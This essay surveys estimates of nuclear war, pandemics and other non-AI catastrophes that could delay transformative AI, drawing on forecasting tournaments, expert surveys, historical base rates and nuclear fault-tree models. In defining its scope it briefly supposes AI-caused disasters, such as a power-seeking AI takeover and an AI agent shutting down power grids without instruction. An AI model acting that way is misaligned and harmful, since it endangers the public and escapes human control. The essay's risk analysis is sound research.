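# Nuclear war, pandemics and other catastrophes before transformative AI

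## What does it mean for a catastrophe to come before transformative AI?

Many researchers expect artificial intelligence to transform the world economy within a few decades, and some expect it within a few years. These forecasts usually depend on trends in computing power, investment and research continuing. A nuclear war, a severe pandemic or the loss of the factories that make advanced chips could interrupt those trends. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay on an internet forum, criticizes AI forecasters for rarely saying whether their dates allow for such shocks, or how likely they think the shocks are.

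In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers accounted for such catastrophes by attaching the proviso "absent defeaters" to each of the three premises in his argument for superintelligence. The premises are that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human; that if there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and that if there is that, there will soon be superintelligence, which he put at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The last step comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a better one still, and so on in an "intelligence explosion".

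He defined a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from manifesting their capacity to create intelligent systems. He assumed that people who can do something will do it if they want to enough and circumstances are reasonably favourable. Motivational defeaters are therefore failures of will, as when people lose interest in building advanced AI or forbid it. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, among which he listed disasters and resource shortages. A broader definition that included anything that stops superintelligence would have made the conclusion nearly trivial. Under his narrower one, a ceiling on intelligence just above the human level, for instance, would refute a premise and would not count as a defeater.

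Chalmers wrote little about disasters themselves. He thought a nuclear war might set technology back enormously, and he could not rule out that global warfare or a nanotechnology accident would stop progress entirely before human-level AI or the stage after it. He also could not rule out that artificial systems would cause such a disaster. Shortages worried him less, since foreseeable energy supplies should last through many generations of machines. He thought motivational defeaters were the most likely but gave no probability for any defeater, because nothing about AI itself could settle how likely a war is. When the philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that humanity might first destroy itself through disease, environmental damage or weapons, Chalmers answered "perhaps so, perhaps not" in *The Singularity: A Reply* and was content with the limited conclusion.

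His time scales made that easier. "Before long" meant within centuries and "soon after" meant within decades. In 2010 he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it somewhat more likely than not by 2100. A longer horizon leaves more time for disasters but also more time to recover from them. Over centuries, his conclusion still holds if a war sets progress back thirty years, and fails only if a disaster ends technical progress more or less permanently. For someone who expects AI in 2035, a thirty-year setback would be an enormous change, but there is less than a decade in which such a war could break out.

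Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put numbers on both sides of this. Ari Allyn-Feuer works on AI at a drug company, and Ted Sanders is an engineer at OpenAI. They estimated the chance of derailment, meaning a disruption that pushes transformative AI past a stated date:

| Cause | Derailment past 2043 | Derailment past 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| War | 30% | 10% |
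| Pandemic | 10% | 5% |
| Severe depression | 5% | 2% |

The later date leaves 57 more years in which a war could happen, yet the chance of derailment falls, because even a delay of decades could be over by 2100. Whether a disaster counts as a derailment depends on the date chosen, but its setback, the number of years by which it postpones transformative AI, does not. If transformative AI was due in 2030, a ten-year setback would move it to 2040, still in time for the 2043 date. If it was due in 2036, the same setback would move it to 2046 and count as a derailment. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also assumed that if transformative AI came by 2043, it would come near the end of the period, and they advised anyone expecting it within five or ten years to cut their derailment estimates substantially. That advice applies to readers who now expect transformative AI sooner than they did in 2023.

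### What counts as transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that can do most economically valuable work and that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. The comparison comes from the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy. Its researcher Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, complained that most people who heard the term imagined something much smaller, like the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than any produced by the Black Death or the two world wars. *Defining and unpacking transformative AI* notes that some writers still apply the term to changes on the scale of earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, and proposes calling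 the more drastic kind "radically transformative AI".

Which disasters come before transformative AI depends on how it is defined. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders require systems that can do nearly all valuable tasks, including physical ones, at human cost or less, and that are already in large-scale use. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a narrower milestone, a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks they do, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of a date before 2039 and a 25% chance of one after 2065. On the median forecast, a war in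 2055 would come after that milestone, but it could still come before transformative AI under the first definition if robots, or the factories to make them, took another decade.

### How large a catastrophe has to be

A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity or cripples the world economy, but researchers set very different thresholds for it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as killing more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, which today means over 800 million deaths. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a survey of 272 AI experts, set the threshold at one million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. Covid-19 exceeded the survey's threshold many times over but fell far short of the Forecasting Research Institute's.

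An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) uses much the same wording. Philosophers still debate the details. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves asks, among other things, whether the loss should be one of potential or of expected value. These differ for a ruined society that could rebuild but probably would not, since it would keep its potential but lose expected value. The dispute has limited bearing on the timing of AI, because existential catastrophes can affect AI development in different ways. Extinction would end it, but a permanent worldwide dictatorship might ruin humanity's prospects and still build AI on schedule.

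Collapse means the loss of industrial production and large-scale government across most of the world. It need not be existential, since survivors might rebuild, but nobody would make advanced chips in the meantime.

None of these lines corresponds very well to the damage to AI. A war in central Africa that killed 10 million people, just over 0.1% of humanity, would be among the worst since 1945, but the companies that design, make and run AI chips would probably carry on much as before. A war over Taiwan with the same death toll could stop the growth of AI computing for years, because most of the best chips come from there. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list a dozen or so ways this could happen. Either side might sabotage the factories or hit them by accident. The engineers might refuse to work for an occupier, imports of neon gas and machine parts might stop, or foreign suppliers might remotely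 disable the machines' software. Some of the ways they list require no fighting. China could redirect the chips to its own market after a peaceful takeover, and the risk of war could scare off investment in new factories. A crisis with hardly any deaths could therefore delay AI more than a war that kills millions somewhere else.

### Where the boundary of "non-AI" runs

A catastrophe counts as non-AI if nature or human decisions cause it, even if AI made it more likely. A catastrophe that an AI system causes by acting on its own does not count. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* makes a similar distinction between "misuse risks", which arise from human decisions, and "accident risks", such as a takeover by a power-seeking AI. Chalmers's situational defeaters include both AI and non-AI disasters. One reason to exclude catastrophes caused by AI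 is that, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out, a pandemic released by transformative AI cannot have delayed the arrival of transformative AI.

The definition includes wars that AI makes more likely, because excluding them would remove some of the most plausible cases. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, argues that automated research would speed up military technology and could end the conditions that now keep the peace, for example by leaving a country unable to retaliate after a nuclear strike. The International Science Council's *Hazards with escalation potential* (2023) identified 10 of 302 known hazards that could escalate globally, and named AI, alongside climate change, as a process that can create or amplify other hazards. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 40% chance of severe war by 2042 in a world on course for transformative AI. They describe this as a substantial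 increase over their estimates without that assumption, which were perhaps 30% for a Chinese attack on Taiwan and 10% for a global war. But if those two risks were independent, the chance of at least one would already be 37%. AI therefore adds between three and ten percentage points to their estimate, depending on how far the two wars overlap.

The line between AI and non-AI catastrophes is sometimes blurry. If a group designs a virus with a chatbot's help, or officers launch missiles because an automated warning system misled them, the catastrophe counts as non-AI because people made the decision. If an AI agent shuts down power grids without anyone's instruction, that counts as an AI catastrophe. Some participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine one without it, while others regarded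 the non-AI routes as substantial risks in their own right. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk to AI if AI progresses rapidly, and roughly 30% if it progresses slowly. Subtracting those shares from the total does not give the non-AI risk as defined here, because forecasters may well have counted a war that AI helped to start as AI-related.

### What AI development needs

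Developers train a large AI model by repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers as it processes huge amounts of data. Both this training and every answer the model later gives require computing power, called compute, which comes from specialized chips.

Engineers at a design company such as Nvidia or Google describe a chip's circuit in code and use specialist software to turn the code into a physical layout. This commonly takes two years or more. The layout then goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips. The main AI chips are leading-edge, meaning they need the most advanced manufacturing process, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. Its machines project the layout onto a disc of silicon called a wafer, etch some material away, add more, and repeat this layer by layer for roughly three months or longer. Another plant cuts up the wafer and mounts the working processors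 beside stacks of fast memory, which other companies make in their own fabs. Server makers build the packaged chips into racks. A data center operator then installs the racks by the thousand, with cooling, network cables and as much electricity as a city might use.

Every step in the chain depends on people and money. Researchers develop the training methods, and much of what fab engineers know about getting a high yield (the share of chips that work) is not written down. A leading-edge fab costs tens of billions of dollars before it sells a chip, so whoever funds it has to expect years of demand.

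Losing these inputs takes effect at different speeds. A long power cut stops a data center as soon as its backup runs out. If a fab is lost, the installed chips keep running, but compute stops growing. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected a move to other fabs to take years, because those fabs would have no spare capacity and engineers would have to adapt each design to a new process and then raise the yield.

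How much the pause matters depends on how much more compute transformative AI requires, which nobody knows. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered requirements ranging from about 100,000 wafers, which they thought would be easy to make, to about a billion, which they thought would be nearly impossible to make by 2043. If the requirement is near the low end, the world might be able to build transformative AI with the chips it already has.

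### From a disaster to a delay

Estimating the years lost to a possible disaster involves four questions, the first of which is whether the disaster happens. Forecasters often start with a base rate, which is how often such an event has happened in the past. They convert it into an annual hazard, the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders counted one depression in about 200 years that slowed American technology. This gave them a hazard of 0.5% a year, or roughly 10% over twenty years, though a single event is very weak evidence for a rate.

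The catastrophe must also happen before transformative AI arrives. A war in 2050 cannot delay AI that arrived in 2035, so each year's risk of catastrophe counts only in proportion to the probability that transformative AI has not yet arrived.

Whether a catastrophe delays transformative AI also depends on what it destroys. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 40% chance of a severe war and a 75% chance that such a war would push transformative AI past their date. Multiplying the two gives the 30% in the table. The remaining 25% covers wars that stay limited or start when AI is nearly finished.

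A single probability of derailment doesn't show how long the setback would last. A war that delays transformative AI by two years and a collapse that delays it by two centuries can both count as one derailment. A catastrophe could even speed up transformative AI. In the discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, the forum version of the essay, one reader objected that a great-power conflict over Taiwan might make transformative AI by 2043 more likely.

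## What do general surveys of catastrophic risk estimate?

Several groups have estimated the risk from many hazards at once, using methods that range from one philosopher's judgment to a four-month tournament. Their totals differ widely, partly because they defined disaster differently. AI accounts for a large part of most totals, so none of them can be used directly to estimate how likely another hazard is to delay AI.

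In 2008, participants at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford estimated the chance that various hazards would wipe out humanity by 2100. Aird (2020) lists their median answers in a database of such estimates. The median for extinction from any cause was 19%. Superintelligent AI and weapons built with molecular nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of single molecules) got 5% each. The largest engineered pandemic got 2%, nuclear wars 1% and the largest natural pandemic 0.05%. Later surveys hardly mention nanotechnology, which shows how much these lists depend on what worries people at the time.

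In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave a personal estimate of about one in six for the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120. He put the chance at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics, and 0.1% each from nuclear war and climate change. He asked readers to trust the orders of magnitude, not the exact numbers.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the much larger Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants estimated long-run risks, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson 2026) reports that 80 were subject experts and 89 were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range predictions. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades, the institute paid bonuses for correctly predicting other participants' answers. A catastrophe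 again meant over a tenth of humanity killed within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

In 2024, the forecasting group Samotsvety used a much lower threshold and a shorter period. Seven of its forecasters estimated the chance that each hazard would directly kill more than a million people within a single year during the next decade. They counted four natural pandemics in the past century, which would imply a 33.5% chance per decade. They settled on 22% after weighing better medicine against the public's reluctance to accept restrictions again after Covid-19. They also gave a 21% chance to "the unexpected", meaning any hazard not on their list.

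| Estimate | Threshold | Period | All causes | War | Pandemics | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference | Extinction | To 2100 | 19% | 1% (nuclear) | 2% engineered, 0.05% natural | 5% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | To 2120 | 17% | 0.1% (nuclear) | 3% engineered, 0.01% natural | 10% |
| Tournament superforecasters | Over 10% of humanity killed within five years | To 2100 | 9% | 4% (nuclear) | 0.8% engineered, 1% natural | 2.1% |
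| Tournament superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people left | To 2100 | 1% | 0.07% (nuclear) | 0.01% engineered, 0.002% natural | 0.4% |
| Samotsvety | Over 1 million deaths in a year | Ten years | No total | 23% (any war) | 2.2% biological weapons, 22% natural | 10% |

The newest assessment came from a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* in October 2026. It covers 17 threats to health and measures most of them in disability-adjusted life years, or years of healthy life lost to illness, disability and early death. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, reports that 15 of the threats each carry an avoidable loss of more than a billion such years by 2100. A billion years is roughly the harm of two Covid-19 pandemics. The avoidable loss is the gap between the best and worst scenarios the commission modelled, and it was largest for obesity,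 at 23.1 billion years. Ranking threats this way is sensible for setting health policy priorities but a poor guide to AI delay, because threats such as obesity and low educational attainment do their damage over decades without shutting factories.

The commission put malicious AI and nuclear war followed by famine in a separate class with "extinction potential". It left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because it considered them too unlikely this century.

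### How independent the estimates are

The commission had no historical record of human extinction to model. Anderson reports that it took its odds from the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which superforecasters put the chance of extinction by AI at 0.4% and AI specialists put it at 3%. The similar numbers in the commission's 2026 medical journal report are therefore not new evidence about these odds. The tournament also asked about extinction caused by AI in any way, while the commission was concerned with malicious AI, so the numbers fit the commission's category only loosely.

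The older estimates are not fully independent either. Aird warns that many people in the database had probably seen each other's numbers or discussed the subject at length. Samotsvety's forecasters drew several inputs from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, including a 10% chance of a war between the United States and China by 2035. Five surveys that agree may therefore amount to two or three independent opinions.

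### What the totals leave out and what they mix in

Extinction would end AI development, but it is a very small part of the risk of delay. In the tournament, superforecasters thought nuclear war was about 54 times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity as to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, so the extinction figure leaves out nearly all the nuclear wars that could delay AI. Rose Hadshar, who summarized the results with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a higher probability of extinction from AI (0.38%) than from nuclear war (0.074%), but a higher probability of catastrophe from nuclear war (4%) than from AI (2.13%).

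Even the 10% threshold could exclude a war over Taiwan, while Samotsvety's threshold of a million deaths includes disasters such as Covid-19 and HIV/AIDS, during which AI research continued. No general survey covers the kind of damage that matters most here, so applying the estimates also requires judging how much each disaster would disrupt AI.

Catastrophes caused by AI alone have to be excluded from the totals, and people disagree about them more than about any other hazard. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and experts with opposing views on AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. If a person's total includes AI, it therefore depends mostly on which of these groups they belong to.

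Subtracting the AI figure from the total is tempting. For superforecasters it would leave 9.05% minus 2.13%, or about 6.9%. But medians do not subtract in this way. Imagine three forecasters who treat AI and everything else as separate risks that simply add up:

| Forecaster | AI | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| C | 10% | 2% | 12% |
| Median | 2% | 3% | 10% |

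The median total minus the median for AI is 8%, but the median for everything else is 3%. The tournament also asked for the total as a separate question, so the total did not have to equal the sum of the parts. The superforecasters' medians for nuclear war, pandemics and natural disasters such as asteroids add up to about 5.9%, a percentage point below the result of the subtraction. A fair reading of their forecasts is about a 6% or 7% chance of a non-AI catastrophe by 2100, although no participant gave that number. The subtraction is worse for the experts because their 20% total comes from specialists in several fields, while the 12% usually quoted for AI comes from about 30 AI experts.

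Estimates of the risk of war can also include wars that AI causes. One Samotsvety forecaster thought superintelligence had a 40% chance of arriving within ten years. The forecaster put the chance of a war above the threshold at 60% if it arrived, because of the instability it would cause, and 25% if it didn't, which gives roughly 40% overall. The 25% is more relevant to whether war might delay superintelligence, since a war that superintelligence causes would come too late to delay it.

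### Why experts and superforecasters disagree

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group in the tournament materially changed the other's views in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The organizers had hoped that discussion would bring the two groups together.

The gap between superforecasters and experts was small for catastrophes with historical precedents. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives medians of 1% for superforecasters and 0.85% for biology experts on a natural pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity. For an engineered pandemic of that size, which has no precedent, the medians were 0.8% and 3% respectively. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that, across the tournament, the groups agreed when they had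 past data and disagreed about things that had never happened.

Selection may explain some of the rest. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement especially concerned about extinction risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been especially drawn to the subject. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons. They could have had a common reason, such as doubts about whether governments can cope with any of these risks, or some people could just expect the worst. Metaculus users put the chance of a similar catastrophe at 30% in the summer of 2022, more than three times the superforecasters' figure. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the site attracts people who already worry about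 such risks.

The wording of a question can matter even more. In a survey of the public that ran alongside the tournament, people who gave extinction risks as odds ("1 in X") gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among participants who were used to probabilities. Unless it was very weak, it would still distort an estimate as small as 0.074%. Forecasts of 4% or 9% are probably less affected, because people use percentages of that size in everyday life.

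### The forecasters' track record

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that both superforecasters and experts had badly underestimated AI progress. Across four measures, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

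This error affects estimates of delay in two ways. Forecasters who expected slow progress probably gave AI too small a share of total risk. They probably also overestimated the wait for advanced AI, and a shorter wait leaves fewer years for a war or pandemic to come first. Their estimates for nuclear war could still be sound, since underestimating AI's mathematical ability is only weak evidence of poor judgment about Russian or Chinese policy.

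The results do not show whose long-range views to trust. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about risk by 2100. Resolving more such questions will help only a little, because a few years without a catastrophe are almost as likely if the risk by 2100 is 20% as if it is 4%.

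### What history suggests

Estimates of catastrophic risk can be checked against the record of past disasters, which does not depend on a forecaster's temperament. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected wars, famines, epidemics, forced labor and natural disasters from Wikipedia's lists and divided each death toll by the world population at the time. Eleven events since 1500 killed at least 1% of humanity in less than a decade, a base rate of about 2% a year. The chance of a disaster fell roughly in proportion to its severity, so events that killed 10% had a rate of about 0.2% a year.

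If that rate held from 2022 to 2100, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be about 14%. The experts' estimate of 20% is higher and the superforecasters' 9% is lower, although both include catastrophes caused by AI. Excluding those, the superforecasters' estimate is 6% or 7%, which implies less than half the historical rate.

The 0.2% figure is shaky. It comes from a curve that Steinhardt fitted mostly to smaller disasters, and at that rate only about one event since 1500 would have qualified. Astral Codex Ten doubts that any event in recorded history meets the tournament's five-year limit, since the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity but took decades. Recorded catastrophes also become more frequent in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which better farming should have made rarer. Steinhardt takes this as a sign that older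 disasters are missing from the lists.

The period since about 1960 has been unusually calm. Using a lower threshold of 0.1% of humanity killed, Steinhardt counted nine famines and five major wars in the first half of the twentieth century, but one of each in the second half. Better food production could keep famines rare permanently, but the decline in major wars may have depended on American dominance, which Steinhardt thinks could be ending. Nuclear weapons have also made the worst possible war far deadlier. A rate somewhat below 0.2% a year seems defensible for non-AI catastrophes, but the evidence does not rule out a rate several times higher or lower.

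### Do survivors undercount disasters?

Nobody can look back on a disaster that killed everyone. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), argued that survivors therefore underestimate how dangerous their world is. Suppose a disaster has probability P of happening in some period, and kills all observers with probability Q if it does. Among the possible worlds that still have observers afterwards, the share with the disaster in their past is

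P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ).

If P is 50% and Q is 90%, 9% of the surviving worlds have such a disaster on record, far below its true probability. If Q is 1%, the share is 49.7%, and the distortion almost disappears. The argument therefore matters little for wars and pandemics that kill a tenth of humanity, because many people survive to record them.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that there is a bias even for the deadliest disasters. The disagreement is about whether our own survival counts as evidence. Compare the dangerous world above with a safer one in which P is only 10%. A survivor who takes survival for granted learns little from a clean record, since 91% of surviving dangerous worlds and 99% of surviving safe ones have one. But survival was much more likely in the safe world, at 91% against 55%. Counting both facts, the chance of surviving with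 a clean record is 90% in the safe world and 50% in the dangerous one, the same figures that someone reading history naively would compare. On this view, the bias arises only when people ignore part of their evidence. Someone who thinks that survival cannot count as evidence, because nobody could have observed anything else, will still see a bias.

Vasco Grilo, a writer on catastrophic risk, argues that extinction from anything other than transformative AI is so unlikely that such disputes hardly matter. Grilo estimates the annual extinction risk from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion, and the risks from asteroids and supervolcanoes at a few in 100 trillion each. The superforecasters' nuclear figure is equivalent to about 10 in a million a year, more than a million times higher. Grilo reasons that extinction or permanent collapse would require enormous losses of both people and infrastructure.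 Pandemics leave infrastructure standing, and Grilo puts the chance that the climatic effects of a nuclear war kill half of humanity before 2050 at about 3 in a million.

Survivors in remote places make extinction very hard to bring about, so the argument for a very low risk is persuasive, but its precise estimate is much less so. An average risk of 6 in a trillion implies less than a one in 100,000 chance that the true annual risk is as high as one in a million. That is a lot of confidence to place in models of an event that has never happened. The disagreement matters little for the timing of AI, because removing extinction from the superforecasters' estimates would barely change their 4% estimate for a nuclear catastrophe.

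## How likely is a nuclear war?

The superforecasters' 4% covers only nuclear wars that kill a tenth of humanity, but a much smaller one could set AI back by years. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) used a lower threshold, the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045, a century after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The study, by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, was the largest survey of nuclear experts when it came out. The median estimate was 5% among 110 experts and 1% among 41 superforecasters. A sample of 401 members of the public gave 10%.

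The estimates behind those medians varied widely. A quarter of the experts gave 1% or less, and another quarter gave 18.5% or more. People with high estimates pointed to tension between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the decline of arms control. People with low estimates replied that deterrence has worked since 1945, and that killing 10 million people would take a large exchange aimed at cities.

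The participants answered in the spring of 2024, about 21 years before the deadline. If the annual hazard *h* stays constant, the chance of getting through all 21 years is (1 − *h*)²¹. For the median expert that chance is 95%, so

*h* = 1 − 0.95^(1/21) ≈ 0.24%.

The same calculation with 99% gives about 0.05% a year for the superforecasters. Over ten years, the risk adds up to 2.4% for the experts and 0.5% for the superforecasters. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from about 0.05% to 1% a year.

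### Which conflicts matter most

The experts thought the rivalry between Russia and NATO was the most likely to cause a nuclear catastrophe, but only by a small margin. The median specialist in that rivalry attributed 25% of the risk to it, and the median among the other experts was 20%. For the Korean Peninsula, the figures were 28% among specialists and 20% among the others. Both groups gave India and Pakistan 15%, while China and the United States got between 10% and 15%. The experts also considered a fifth rivalry, between Israel and Iran.

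Participants also estimated how their forecasts would change if certain events happened before 2030. "Fighting" here means conflict that causes more than 500 deaths in a calendar year.

| Event before 2030 | Experts: chance | Experts: risk multiplied by | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: risk multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate nuclear detonation, other than a test | 1% | 4 | 0.5% | 6.7 |
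| Fighting between Russia and the US | 5% | 3.1 | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| Fighting between Russia and another NATO member | 10% | 3 | 5.5% | 1.9 |
| Fighting between China and the US | 10% | 1.8 | 6% | 2 |
| Fighting between India and Pakistan | 20% | 1.4 | 6.5% | 1 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 1.5 | 30% | 1.2 |

The median expert thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan was 25% likely by 2030. An invasion would multiply the nuclear risk by 2.3, raising a 5% risk to 11.5%. Futures with an invasion would then contribute 2.9 percentage points (a quarter of 11.5%), more than half of the 5%. If that is right, much of the nuclear risk falls in futures where chip production is already in danger, and adding the risk of a nuclear war to the risk of a Taiwan war would count some futures twice.

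The calculation is rough, because only 36 experts supplied the multiplier and medians from different groups do not combine exactly. It also fits poorly with the modest share of the risk that experts assigned to China and the United States. An invasion could signal a more dangerous world as well as cause one, and the survey did not separate the two. Many participants struggled to keep such forecasts consistent, and the researchers dropped at least one incoherent answer from 50 of the 151.

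### What eighty years without a nuclear war can show

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some teams in the 2022 tournament estimated the risk with the "rule of three", which holds that if something has not happened in *n* years, its annual rate is probably below 3/*n*. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, so the rate is probably below 3.7%. The record is weak evidence of how far below 3.7% the rate is. The chance of 81 years without a catastrophe is 96% at the superforecasters' estimate of the annual risk, 82% at the experts' estimate, and still 44% at an annual risk of 1%.

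Near misses provide more data, but interpreting them takes more judgment. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman 2022) lists 11 other dangerous episodes from the Cold War and 14 since 1990. Martin Hellman, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, considers the 1962 crisis by far the worst of the Cold War. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, put the odds of escalation at one in 100, while Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war between one in three and even. During the crisis, American destroyers attacked three Soviet submarines that, unknown to both men, carried nuclear torpedoes.

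Hellman estimates that before Russia invaded Ukraine, the risk of a major nuclear war was around 1% a year, give or take a factor of three. At 10% a year, the chance of going sixty years without such a war would be only one in 400. At 0.1% a year, humanity could expect to last 1,000 years. But that period would include ten to twenty crises like the Cuban missile crisis, and Hellman doubts humanity would survive ten of them.

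The upper bound is sound, but the lower one depends almost entirely on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was. Hellman estimates that such a crisis has more than a 10% chance of ending in full-scale war. One crisis every sixty years with exactly a 10% chance gives 0.17% a year, which is closer to the 0.1% he rejects than to the 1% he accepts. Kennedy's odds would give 0.6% to 0.8%, and Bundy's less than 0.02%. Other routes to war would raise each figure. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) collects more near misses, but these help only if someone can say how close each one came to war.

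In October 2022, Hellman compared the risk of nuclear war over Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once a year, or about 17% annually. At that rate, the next three years of fighting had a 42% chance of leading to a major nuclear war. None occurred, which is mild evidence that the figure was too high.

### Models of how a war could start

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses a fault tree, a method engineers use for nuclear power plants, which breaks a disaster down into the steps that have to go wrong. It studies one route to war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what its leaders believe is a counterattack. In the American system, a warning from one type of sensor leads officers to hold a first conference. If a second type of sensor seems to confirm the warning, they hold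 another. If they are then highly confident that the attack is real, a third conference brings in the president. The president may have up to half an hour to decide how to respond if the missiles are coming from another continent, but almost no time if they are coming from a nearby submarine.

The rates for the early steps come from data for 1977 to 1983, when there were between 43 and 255 first conferences a year and either none or two second ones. The researchers had no failures to count for the final steps, so they started by treating every probability of failure as equally likely, then updated on the number of harmless cases. After *n* harmless cases, the average probability is 1/(*n* + 2), so after ten harmless alarms the estimated chance that the next will go a step further is still one in twelve.

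The median result was 0.9% a year, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would believe an alarm only during a crisis, the median fell to 0.3%. These numbers depend heavily on the starting assumption because there are so few cases to correct it. The experts in the 2024 survey gave a 1.3% chance that any country would mistakenly launch a nuclear weapon in this way before 2030, or about 0.2% a year. The superforecasters gave about 0.02% a year.

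The fault tree is more useful for comparing causes and remedies. In it, ordinary false alarms were over ten times as likely as nuclear terrorism to produce a mistaken warning at the highest level. Keeping each country's missile submarines far from the other's coasts would give leaders more time and cut the median risk by two-thirds.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) examines what happens once a crisis has begun. It draws on three workshops held in 2024 with 36 forecasters, nuclear specialists and other experts. Participants read about imaginary crises in 2029 between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China, each of which had already killed 25 people. They then estimated the chance of crossing five further thresholds: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use by the adversary in the region, American nuclear use and a nuclear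 attack on a US state.

For one crisis with China, the estimates for the last threshold differed by a factor of 10²⁰. Disagreements multiply along the chain, so someone who gives each of the five steps a 10% chance arrives at one in 100,000, while someone who gives each 1% arrives at one in 10 billion. Many of the people who gave the smallest numbers probably just meant "never". The nuclear specialists and the forecasters did not differ systematically, so consulting more of either would not obviously resolve the disagreement. Estimates of what would follow the first use of a nuclear weapon agreed somewhat more. In about two-thirds of cases, they implied that a nuclear war was likelier to stop early than to become all-out.

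Since the Carnegie estimates all assume that a crisis has started, they cannot give an annual hazard. The other methods can:

| Source | Event | Annual hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people | 0.05% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people | 0.24% |
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale nuclear war by one route | 0.02–0.5% |
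| Hellman, before the war in Ukraine | Major nuclear war | About 1% |
| Barrett and colleagues | US or Russian launch after a false alarm | 0.9% |

The survey figures deserve more weight than the models, because participants could consider every route to war and use the models as evidence. But experts have given high estimates before. In a 2005 survey of 79 security specialists, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of a nuclear attack of any size, including terrorism, somewhere in the world within ten years, or 2.2% a year. No such attack happened in that period.

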